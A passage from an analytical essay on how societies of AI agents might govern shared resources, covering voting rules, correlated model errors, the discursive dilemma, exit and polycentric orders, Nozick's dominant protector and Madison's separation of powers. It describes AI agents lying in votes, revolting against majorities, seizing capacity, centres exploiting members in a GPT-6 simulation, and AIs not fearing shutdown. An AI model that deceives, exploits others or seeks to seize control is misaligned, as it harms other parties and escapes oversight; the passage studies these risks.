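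Voting by computing power needs no such registrar, because an agent that splits into copies has the same total computing power as before. Bitcoin, a digital currency, works roughly like this, since participants add to its shared record of payments in proportion to the computing power they use. Some other digital currencies weight each participant's vote by a deposit, or stake, that it can lose by cheating. This gives the largest voters a reason to protect the system, but it also lets them run it, as property owners do in Aristotle's timocracy.

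A commenter in *Ideas wanted* asks whether an em that runs at ten times normal speed should get ten votes, because a four-year term would feel like 40 years to it. Another answers that this would give the rich more power if ems can buy speed. Still, if votes are weighted by strength, the side that wins the vote would probably also win a fight, so the losers have less to gain from starting one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

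Voting can also help a group find the right answer. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If each member is right more than half the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

Suppose each of three voters is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. For any odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right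 about 92 per cent of the time with eleven voters and more than 99.99 per cent of the time with 101. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, however, the majority of eleven voters is right about 25 per cent of the time.

Eleven identical copies that see the same evidence and give the same answer are still right only 70 per cent of the time. If seven of the eleven voters are copies of one model and the other four are independent, the copies decide every vote and the group's accuracy is still 70 per cent. If the seven share a single vote, the group has five independent voters and its accuracy rises to 84 per cent. Limiting copies' votes can therefore improve a group's decisions as well as stop a race to make more copies.

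The theorem applies only when a question has a correct answer and the voters are trying to find it. Whether the grid controller needs a new forecast to prevent a blackout has a correct answer. It is less clear that there is one for how much capacity a hospital deserves compared with a supermarket, and the agents' principals want different answers. Even on the factual question, the purchasing agent might deny that there is an emergency to get the capacity for itself.

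### Models that make the same mistakes

Replacing copies of one model with different models may not make their votes independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A rule giving each model one vote would count those shared errors twice.

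Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much overlapping mistakes reduce the accuracy of a group vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of a thousand pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

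Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, the estimate is 2.18. Adding more voters whose errors are equally correlated can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

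Panels of ten people were worth about four to six independent votes by a similar estimate. That comparison favours people, because Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. But the nine models did no better on another test with more definite answers, picking the better of two responses, where they were worth 2.0 independent votes.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen would have expected about 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but they illustrate a limit on any vote, since a group cannot choose an answer that none of its members gives.

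A small number of questions that every voter gets wrong can remove much of the benefit Condorcet promised from majority voting. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but everyone is wrong on the same 20 per cent of questions. Each voter is then right on 87.5 per cent of the rest. A majority vote of eleven is right just under 80 per cent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

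A group can also vote down a correct answer that some of its members gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so a shared mistake could easily win the vote.

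Mixing models from different developers may help less than it seems. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20 per cent, reducing *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found such a fall in correlation when models were paired with others from different families instead of the same one. With one method of reading the models' internal judgements, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, because shared errors also depend on how accurate each model is.

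Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. The test misses errors that both models make without contradicting themselves, and a model trained to avoid contradictions would almost always pass.

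A group that only wanted correct answers might do better to follow its most accurate member. But Kohli notes that identifying that member requires a set of questions with known answers. Rival AIs may also refuse to let one of them decide, however accurate it is. A vote could be useful to them mainly because no member trusts another to judge alone.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Voting can also lead a group to contradict itself. Suppose the agents in the data centre have agreed that the grid controller gets priority if and only if a blackout is likely tonight and no other data centre can run the forecast. Three AI judges vote on whether the rule applies.

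| | Is a blackout likely? | Is every other data centre full? | Should the controller get priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the rule correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority refuses the priority that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It could be a serious problem for AIs that must justify their rulings to each other, since the losing side can point out that the group's own findings support its position.

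Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can avoid the problem while meeting four conditions. Song applies these conditions to AIs in *The Many Kings Problem*. The procedure must work for any consistent set of opinions the members might hold. It must treat all members equally. It must treat all claims alike, so that the group's verdict on each claim depends only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. It must always produce a complete and consistent set of verdicts. The result holds for any group of two or more that has to judge two claims and their combination.

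With three judges, the table is enough for a proof. If a procedure treats judges and claims alike, its verdict on a claim can depend only on how many judges accept it. When two judges accept a claim, the third accepts its denial, and the group must accept either the claim or its denial, but not both. The procedure must therefore always side with the majority or always side with the minority. If it sides with the majority, it accepts both conditions but refuses priority. If it sides with the minority, it rejects both conditions but grants priority. Both outcomes break the rule that priority is granted exactly when both conditions are met.

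The theorem rules out only a procedure with all four properties. It doesn't show that diverse AIs can never agree on constitutional questions, although Song takes results like this as a reason to think so. Institutions manage by giving up one of the properties. Appeal courts commonly count the judges' votes on the outcome, which may leave the court without a collective view on the reasons. The three judges could instead vote on the two conditions and let the rule determine the outcome. They could let one judge decide all questions about electricity, which gives up equality. Or they could accept only what all of them believe and leave other questions open.

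A group avoids the dilemma if its judges can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. Identical copies of an AI also avoid the dilemma, since they give identical answers, but voting doesn't make them more accurate.

The choice of procedure changes the result in the table, where the group grants priority if it votes on the conditions and refuses it if it votes on the outcome. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 70 per cent of the time, independently. If both conditions hold, the group decides correctly about 61 per cent of the time by voting on the conditions and about 49 per cent by voting on the outcome. If neither holds, it wrongly grants priority about 5 per cent of the time by voting on the conditions and about 2 per cent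 by voting on the outcome. A group that fears blackouts more than wasted capacity should therefore vote on the conditions.

This lets the judges manipulate the vote. Judge A opposes priority but believes a blackout is likely. If the group votes on the conditions and A answers honestly, the controller gets priority. If A falsely says a blackout is unlikely, that condition fails by two to one and A gets the outcome it prefers. AIs that can predict one another's votes may easily work out which lies would change the result.

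### Why losers would obey

Counting votes doesn't force the losing side to accept the result. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski describes democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and explains it as a bargain that both sides keep out of self-interest. The losers accept defeat because they expect a fair chance of winning later and because a revolt would be damaging and might fail. The winners have to hold the next election for similar reasons.

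Suppose two groups of AIs vote in each of ten terms for control of a data centre. The winner of each vote gets 70 units of capacity for that term and the loser gets 30. The group that lost the first vote could revolt, with a 45 per cent chance of taking all 100 units for all ten terms and a 55 per cent chance of getting nothing. Each side would lose the equivalent of 100 units in total from the fighting. The expected value of a revolt is therefore 0.45 × 1,000 − 100, or 350 units.

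If the loser has an even chance in every later vote, obeying is worth 30 + 9 × 50, or 480, so it obeys. The winner can expect 520 from continuing to hold votes and 450 from a fight, so it also keeps the bargain. The loser would still do better by obeying if its chance of winning each later vote were lower, as long as it was above about 14 per cent.

A permanent minority has no such chance. It gets 30 units in each of ten terms, 300 in total, so it prefers to revolt. Copying makes a permanent minority more likely, because copies with the same goal vote together every time. If 60 of a hundred agents always agree, the other 40 never win, even if each vote is fair. Agents with varied goals could form different majorities on different questions, so each would lose often but could hope to win again. The hospital and the grid operator might outvote the company on emergencies, and the hospital and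 the company might outvote the grid operator on prices.

AIs could make losing a vote less serious by voting more often. A government may hold office for four or five years, but agents could vote every hour on who controls the data centre. More frequent votes don't help a minority that loses every time.

Rapid changes in power can break the bargain even if future votes would be close. Suppose the winner uses its 70 units to improve its models, and by the second term the loser's chance of winning a fight has fallen from 45 to 10 per cent. Revolting then would be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100, or −10, so the loser wouldn't resist if the winner cancelled all further votes and took everything. If the loser expects this, obeying is worth only the 30 units it gets in the first term, while revolting at once is worth 350. The winner might promise to keep holding elections, but the loser couldn't rely on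 that promise, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. Change in both directions is less dangerous, because if the lead often changes hands, the current winner may soon need the protection of the rules it is tempted to break.

Przeworski also suggested that each side can learn from an election roughly how a fight would go, because the side with more voters can usually raise more fighters. Among AIs, a vote count may be a poor guide to strength. In the earlier example, one vote per principal lets the hospital and the company together outvote a grid operator that owns 60 per cent of the computing power. The grid operator might not accept many such defeats. Weighting votes by power would satisfy it, but could leave the hospital permanently in the minority.

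Wealth seems to help human democracies survive. Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer per person than Argentina was in 1975. One explanation is that prosperous people have little to gain from taking everything and a lot to lose in a civil war. The same may be true of an AI that values each extra unit of a good less as it gets more. An AI that values the thousandth unit as much as the first would not become more peaceful as it grew richer.

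Salmi (2022), in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, expects AIs to accept punishments, such as a cut in their electricity, because resisting would bring worse ones. This requires the majority to keep control of the electricity, and Salmi admits that it would be harder with a single very powerful AI than with a large group. The AIs must also want to avoid the punishments, and some may not fear shutdown. For such AIs, Bostrom and Shulman suggest threatening their goals and penalising whoever made them.

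Salmi also raises the difficulty that an AI might be able to reprogram itself instantly. A party that loses a vote can normally look for allies before the next one, but an ally that could change its aims so quickly would be too risky to rely on. Without dependable allies, a small group could remain a minority even when many others sometimes agreed with it. Salmi thinks AIs might therefore keep their political opinions stable to have any influence.

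The majority could also give a permanent minority a larger share in return for obeying. In the ten-term example, the minority would do as well by obeying as by revolting if it got 35 units a term instead of 30. The majority would have 65 units a term, or 650 in all, compared with 450 from a fight. But the minority has to believe that it will keep getting the larger share after it has become too weak to revolt, so it would want limits on the majority that a later vote could not remove.

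## Many small centres that members can leave

A minority that loses every vote might leave instead of revolting. If the other agents in a data centre keep outvoting the hospital's scheduler, it could move its work elsewhere, or it and the grid controller could rent another data centre together. Exit is a member's power to leave a group and join or start another. If many agents have this power, their groups must compete for members, and no group has to rule the others.

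A polycentric order has several independent centres of decision that coexist and compete for members. Among AIs, a centre is the agent to which the members of a group have handed their decisions. The idea comes from the study of American cities. Reformers used to complain that places like Los Angeles had too many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and they wanted a single government for each urban area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called this single government "Gargantua" in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They thought it would run harbours and airports well but might take two or three years to improve a pavement. They argued that many small governments could also do well if they competed, made contracts with each other and had some way to settle conflicts.

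Their main example was the Lakewood Plan. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, it and other new cities nearby bought most of their services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. A city that disliked the county's price or service could do the work itself, hire a neighbouring city or, for jobs such as street sweeping, hire a private firm. In response, the county changed how it ran its police, fire and library services. Residents could also compare cities and move to the one they liked best.

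Problems that crossed city borders were harder to solve. No single city had much reason to pay for controlling smog that its neighbours also produced. Cities that pumped water from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts. When Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct, it offered the water to surrounding areas only if they became part of the city. They were free to refuse, but the option to leave puts little pressure on a centre that controls something its members badly need. The policy caused so much opposition that a coalition of cities, in which Los Angeles was one member among many, organised the next aqueduct.

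The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later compared police departments in several American cities. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large central department did better than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods, although areas benefited from having only a few crime laboratories and radio services. She went on to study fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that many people share. The users often managed these themselves, without a private owner or a government in charge. The groups that lasted usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Most members could also take part in changing the rules.

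Fishers can't easily move to another coast, so these groups probably relied more on voice than on exit. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication.

Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define a polycentric order as many centres of decision with limited, independent powers under an overarching set of rules. These shared rules distinguish it from anarchy, where nothing would stop a centre from forcing a member that left to return. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in a paper also called *Polycentricity*, admitted that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected these rules in 1961. He added that no single office in a polycentric system has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

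A balance among great powers also has several centres, but they restrain each other by threatening to fight, whereas a centre in a polycentric order behaves well because its members might leave. The number of centres may also differ. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing AIs with a "fully diluted" world that has almost infinitely many. A polycentric order could have any number between those extremes, as long as members can move between centres.

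### How large a group can grow before exit stops working

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models agents that can hand their decisions to a centre. Suppose every agent needs a security service that costs the same however many agents share it. Agents that form a group can split the cost, but their centre might use its power to take more than its share.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the experiment |
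|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of agents | 30 |
| *m* | Size of a group, including its centre | Varies |
| *κ* | Cost that a group splits equally in each round | 1 |
| *ℓ* | What a member loses per round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| *d* | What the centre takes per round from each member it exploits | 0.4 |
| *δ* | Chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
| *L* | Lock-in: number of rounds before members can leave | 5 |
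| *α* | Chance that an exploited member finds out and leaves at the next opportunity | 1 |

An agent on its own pays *κ* per round. A member of an honest group pays *κ*/*m* and also loses *ℓ*, so joining is worthwhile if *κ* − *κ*/*m* is at least *ℓ*. Rearranging gives the lower limit:

*m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*)

With the values in the table this is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. Each member of a pair would have a cost of 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1, which is more than the cost of 1 it would have alone. In a group of three the cost would be 0.93, and in a group of thirty only 0.63. Sharing costs therefore always gives agents a reason to prefer larger groups. The centre does even better than its members, because it keeps control and doesn't lose *ℓ*.

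The upper limit depends on the centre's temptation to cheat. Suppose it starts to exploit one member at the beginning of a lock-in period. It gains *d* in each of the *L* rounds, but each later round counts for a little less because the game might end first. The expected gain is

*d*(1 + *δ* + … + *δ*^(*L* − 1)) = *d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)/(1 − *δ*),

which is 1.96 with the values in the table.

If the member then leaves, the remaining members split the bill among one fewer. The centre's own share rises by *κ*/(*m* − 1) − *κ*/*m*, which equals *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This extra cost begins after *L* rounds and, if nobody takes the empty place, continues for the rest of the game. The expected loss is therefore

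*αδ*^*L* × *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × 1/(1 − *δ*).

The centre has no reason to cheat as long as this loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1 − *δ* from both sides and rearranging gives

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *αδ*^*L κ*/(*d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)).

If *C* is the right-hand side, the largest group in which exit deters cheating is (1 + √(1 + 4*C*))/2, rounded down. Here *C* is about 48.5, which lies between 7 × 6 = 42 and 8 × 7 = 56, so the limit is seven. A centre with a group of seven would expect to gain 1.96 by exploiting a member and lose 2.26 by driving that member out. With a group of eight it would lose only 1.70. With a group of thirty it would lose 0.11, because each agent's share of the bill is almost the same when twenty-nine split it as when thirty do.

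A centre that has no reason to exploit one member has no reason to exploit several either, because each departure shrinks the group and the centre loses more from the next one. The bill doesn't have to be fixed. The two limits exist in a similar form whenever the cost per member falls as a group grows and each extra member reduces it by less than the one before.

Thirty agents in groups of three to seven need between five and ten centres. A single centre would use the fewest resources, but the members' ability to leave would not stop it from exploiting them. If exploited members leave only half the time, *C* falls to about 24.3 and the maximum group size falls to five, because 5 × 4 = 20 is below *C* and 6 × 5 = 30 is above it. The thirty agents would then need at least six centres.

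The length of lock-in matters even more. If members could leave after every round, the limit would rise from seven to sixteen, so two centres could serve all thirty agents. If they had to stay for twenty rounds, it would fall to three. AIs that can move their work in seconds might therefore form larger honest groups than people could. But centres would have a reason to make leaving difficult, for instance by storing members' records in a format that no rival can read. ProMarket reports that companies already invest heavily in keeping customers, sometimes by adding obstacles to leaving. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* generally treats loyalty as the only thing that makes leaving hard, which would be too optimistic for such cases.

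Groups above the upper limit can still exist if their members tolerate some exploitation, or if something other than members' ability to leave stops the centre from exploiting them. With the values in the table, though, an exploited member gives up 1 + 1/*m* per round, so it would always do better alone.

### Thirty agents and their centres

To see what AI agents would do in this situation, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of simulations, with thirty copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in each simulation. In one simulation of each pair, all thirty agents began under a single centre chosen at random. In the other, the agents began independently, one volunteer became a centre, and the rest decided whether to join it. Each simulation lasted twenty epochs of five rounds.

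Between epochs, exploited members had to leave their centres. Each centre then decided whether to continue, and its remaining members decided whether to stay. Free agents could volunteer to lead a new group, and if several did, the program picked one at random. The other free agents joined a centre or stayed alone. An agent that had left a centre could not rejoin it at once, but before each later choice it had a 50 per cent chance of regaining that option.

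Agents could see the size of every group but knew about exploitation only if they had suffered it or carried it out themselves. They were instructed to maximise their own total payoff, and the instructions used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. The results are therefore evidence of how these models pursue an assigned selfish goal, and weaker evidence of whether they would cheat in ordinary use.

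| | Began under one centre | Began independently |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres appeared in every run. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted an epoch as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven members, regardless of what the other agents did. By that measure, 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric. But agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of that size, so the runs were far from an order in which every agent belonged to a group small enough for exit to work. Low fees drew agents into larger groups, some with as many as fourteen members. The centres of these groups exploited their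 members, the exploited members left, and new groups formed. No run settled into a lasting arrangement, although one stayed polycentric for ten epochs in a row.

The centres took most of the benefit. When the agents began under one centre, the centres' share was more than 100 per cent because the other members, taken together, did worse than they would have done alone. This happened in four of the five runs. When the agents began independently, members gained a little in all five runs but kept only 8.1 per cent of the total benefit. Beginning under one centre may therefore leave members worse off long after that centre has lost its monopoly, though five pairs of runs are too few to be confident about this.

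The centres would have received some of their share even if they had been honest, because a centre doesn't incur the penalty for giving up control. In an honest group of seven, the centre saves 0.86 a round and its six members save 0.26 each, so the centre gets 36 per cent of the total. In an honest group of three, it gets 83 per cent. The centres' shares of 104.4 and 91.9 per cent therefore overstate how much they gained by cheating, especially if many groups were small.

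Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history and options. Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 per cent of 4,551 decisions and Sol in 99.2 per cent. They differed more on whether to exploit members once in charge. In 1,988 such decisions, Luna began to exploit at least one more member 31.8 per cent of the time and Sol 41.8 per cent.

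Both models began new exploitation more often in larger groups, roughly as the theory predicts. Luna did so in 20.8 per cent of cases in groups of three to seven and 28.0 per cent in larger groups, while Sol's rates were 31.5 and 44.0 per cent. But under the theory, a centre with a group of three to seven should not exploit anyone if departures are permanent. When Luna did exploit, it chose 82 per cent of the available members, compared with 74 per cent for Sol.

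Sol's answers didn't change what happened in the simulations, so nobody yet knows how a society of thirty Sol agents would develop. Its members might leave more cautiously, or its centres might drive them out faster. The comparison shows that dividing power among many centres doesn't determine how each centre will use it. If all the centres ran on the same model, they might cheat in the same situations, and members would then gain nothing by moving from one to another.

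### Why leaving did not deter the centres

Every exploited member in the experiment left, yet the centres continued to exploit. The model assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations, members who left one centre looked for another. A centre could therefore lose three members and gain three new ones before the next epoch began.

A centre loses little from a departure if it can quickly replace the member. If a centre with a group of seven fills the empty place after one epoch, it loses 0.024 a round for five rounds, or about 0.11 in total, compared with the 1.96 it gained by exploiting the member. The place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the centre lost by cheating, and the simulations lasted only 100. If centres can always replace a leaver after one epoch, exit deters cheating only in a group of two, which is too small to be worth joining.

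This seems to have figured in Sol's reasoning more often than in Luna's. Sol chose to exploit someone in 440 decisions where Luna did not. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a program to sort the words of the models' explanations into themes. In these cases, the higher fees that would follow a departure made up 67 per cent of the weight in Luna's explanations and 3 per cent in Sol's. Turnover and replacement members made up 15 per cent in Luna's and 65 per cent in Sol's. The prompt had mentioned that replacements might arrive, so neither model had to infer this. A model's explanation may also differ from what caused its choice. Still, Sol's reasoning fits the rules of the simulation better, which suggests that more capable agents could be harder to restrain by exit alone.

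A bad reputation could make it harder for a centre to replace members who leave. The agents could see that a centre's group had shrunk but could not ask its former members why. If former members could warn others, a centre that cheated one member might be unable to attract anyone for a long time. Members could also deter exploitation by agreeing to leave together. If all six members of a group of seven left permanently once the centre exploited any of them, the centre would lose more than 80, while exploiting all six for an epoch would gain it about 12. Members would have to find out how the centre had treated the others, and agree to leave even when they had done well themselves.

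Reputation works only if a cheat can't return under a new name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes today's identity registries and reputation systems for AI agents as largely immature. It gives the example of the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents share an environment. The agents there had to build their own public page on the code-sharing site GitHub so that outside agents could find and contact them.

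AI centres may also be able to replace members by copying themselves, which human leaders cannot do. A copy that earned enough to pay its share of the bill would be as useful to the centre as the member that left. Being able to leave would then give members little leverage unless they brought something a copy could not provide, such as their own hardware or a principal willing to pay.

### Nozick's argument that one protector will win

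The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that companies selling protection would not stay small and numerous. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people without a government who agree to defend one another. They get tired of always being on call, and quarrelsome members drag the rest into their fights. So some people start companies that sell protection, with procedures for deciding which complaints are justified. Several companies operate in the same area, and eventually one tries to punish another's customer.

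If one company always wins such fights, the loser's customers switch to it. If each company wins near its own base, customers move or switch until each company has its own territory. If the companies are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid more expensive fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights, which is very like a state, though nobody planned it.

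Most markets don't end this way, because a customer can be satisfied with the second-best product. But second-best protection may be almost useless against somebody with the best. Suppose 60 of 100 agents use the strongest protector, which always wins, and the other 40 use a weaker one. Each of the 40 would lose a dispute with any of the 60. If ten of the 40 switch, the remaining 30 would lose to 70 agents, so they have even more reason to switch.

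Exit therefore makes the largest group larger here, because customers abandon protectors that lose, whereas in the delegation model it helps to keep groups small, because members abandon centres that abuse them. People sometimes choose a group because it can punish its members. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* notes that human subjects in one well-known experiment moved voluntarily to groups with penalties, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave language models a similar choice in every round of a game.

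The economist Murray Rothbard expected protection companies to keep competing, as firms do in other markets. According to *Anarchy State and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, he and Nozick agreed that most customers would want companies that settled disputes peacefully. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what to call the result. Nozick would count companies that all obeyed one court as a single system, even if they still competed on price.

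*Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?* uses evidence on private security firms to test Nozick's argument that protection naturally tends towards monopoly. If he were right, firms should be largest and fewest where governments regulate them least, but the evidence it cites suggests the opposite. This evidence is useful on the cost of running a large security firm but weaker against Nozick, because his argument depends on protectors fighting each other, and the police would stop security guards from doing that in the countries where they work.

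### Do AI groups meet Nozick's conditions?

Many groups of AIs would remain useful to their members even if rival groups grew larger. If thirty agents share the cost of a forecasting service, it is just as useful to them when another group grows to three hundred. In the delegation model, a rival's strength doesn't make a group's services worse. Many groups formed to save money could therefore coexist, provided that larger groups don't use their strength against smaller ones.

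Groups formed for protection come closer to Nozick's case, but they meet his conditions only if the stronger side usually wins. If defending a computer system is much easier than attacking it, a small protector could keep its members safe from a large one, and they would have no reason to switch. If attack is easier, weaker protectors would lose their members. This could happen much faster than among people, because an AI might compare protectors and switch within minutes of hearing about a defeat.

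Separate territories also look less likely among AIs. Nozick's companies could divide land because a person lives in one place and mostly quarrels with neighbours. An AI agent may deal with agents all over the world in the same hour, so two companies could not avoid each other by drawing a border. That leaves one winning company or a common court, and either could cover a much larger area than any existing state. A common court that nobody could defy would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if thousands of separate groups operated under it.

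Nozick also considers an "outlaw agency" that attacks and robs people. Other protectors might unite against it, and people might refuse to deal with its customers. He doubts that a boycott would work unless very little could stay secret and customers lost more from the boycott than they gained from the agency's wider protection. An AI agent could hide which protector it used, or deal through a copy with no known connection to it. Nozick expects an openly criminal agency to have a harder time than a state, because people would not willingly pay its taxes or fight its battles. An AI outlaw might not need willing people if it could fight with copies of itself.

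*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes deliberately creating something like a dominant protector. Its "AI Leviathan" would be a large group of AIs that hand over power in exchange for protection and act together against any AI that tries to exploit the others. The delegation model suggests that members should worry about this arrangement, because the larger the group, the less the AI in charge would lose when a member left, and a member that left a dominant protector would face it alone.

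The cities around Los Angeles did not have this problem, partly because the state of California would have intervened if one city had sent its police to seize a neighbour's customers. The state's courts also decided the cities' disputes over water. The cities' freedom to switch suppliers therefore depended on an authority above them, and AI groups might need a similar authority to protect a member's right to leave. Vincent Ostrom would answer that this authority need not be a single body, since federal, state and local police in the United States all use force and none has a monopoly on it.

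Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) examines the problem in a distant future where many different societies spread through space. Nozick's "nightwatchman state" only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its members against attack. Forethought considers whether superintelligent surveillance could do a similar job among these societies. They might differ in every other way, and their members might be free to move between them. But if the same watchman were present in all of them, moving would not protect anyone from it.

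## Constitutions that divide power among AIs

A central authority strong enough to protect every group of AIs could also seize their resources. The AIs could reduce this danger by splitting the authority's power, so that one body makes rules, another enforces them and a third hears complaints, under a constitution that none of the three can change alone.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that manage buildings, gives such a constitution four features. It binds all agents, whoever built them. It governs how agents make, change and repeal ordinary rules, such as tariffs and access rights. It is harder to amend than those rules. Mechanisms separate from the agents enforce it while the agents work. In a data centre, the constitution might guarantee every agent some capacity and require 80 of 100 votes to change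 the guarantee. A permanent minority of 40 could then block a cut to its share, which it could not do if 51 votes were enough.

This helps only if the agents that control the capacity respect the guarantee. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and thought they needed stronger backing.

### Madison's two arguments

Madison defended the proposed constitution in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788. *Federalist 10* is about factions, groups whose shared interest or passion sets them against the rights of other citizens or the good of the whole community. Voting defeats a minority faction, though it can still be a nuisance, but voting doesn't stop a majority faction from oppressing everyone else. Madison thought this oppression less likely in a large republic, which contains so many different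 interests that few schemes would benefit a majority. Even if one did, the people who stood to gain would struggle to discover how many they were and act together.

Suppose three groups of AIs share a data centre, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of gaining from a scheme to take capacity from the others. The chance that a majority gains is about 22 per cent. With eleven groups the chance is 8 per cent, and with 101 it is less than 0.01 per cent. But if 60 of the 101 groups share a goal, they gain or lose together, and the chance rises to 30 per cent.

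Madison's argument therefore depends on a larger population having more varied interests, which may not be true of AIs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Madison also assumed that conspirators communicate slowly and distrust each other more as their numbers grow, but both obstacles may be weaker for AIs.

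In *Federalist 51* (reproduced by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023), Madison says the main protection is to give the people who hold each office "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A president's veto is one such means. The motive is ambition, because an officeholder whose power comes from the office will fight to keep that office strong. Madison also wanted officials to depend as little as possible on other branches for their pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries at will, he thought, their independence in everything else would be nominal.

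An AI judge depends on computing power as a human judge depends on a salary. The judge is not independent if the AI that makes the rules can retrain it or switch off its machines.

It is harder to give AIs a motive to defend their offices. Madison assumed that officeholders want power and want their own office to hold it. Members of the US Congress often don't act this way, and defend a president of their own party even when the president weakens Congress. Copies of one model with a shared goal might likewise let one office weaken another if they held all three. Developers also try to train AIs not to seek power, and an AI without any ambition might let another office take over its work. Developers could instead train each AI to defend its office as part of its job, but the constitution would then depend on successful training, even though it was partly meant to keep people safe if training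 failed.

### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a detailed division of power for agents that belong to different owners. Agents make the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge the results. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single participant can alter. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) set out the same model a month earlier.

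Suppose 200 agents have a shared budget for building a traffic-forecasting service. They begin by deciding how to split the work:

1. An agent proposes a list of tasks, with budgets and deadlines, and finds at least five sponsors.
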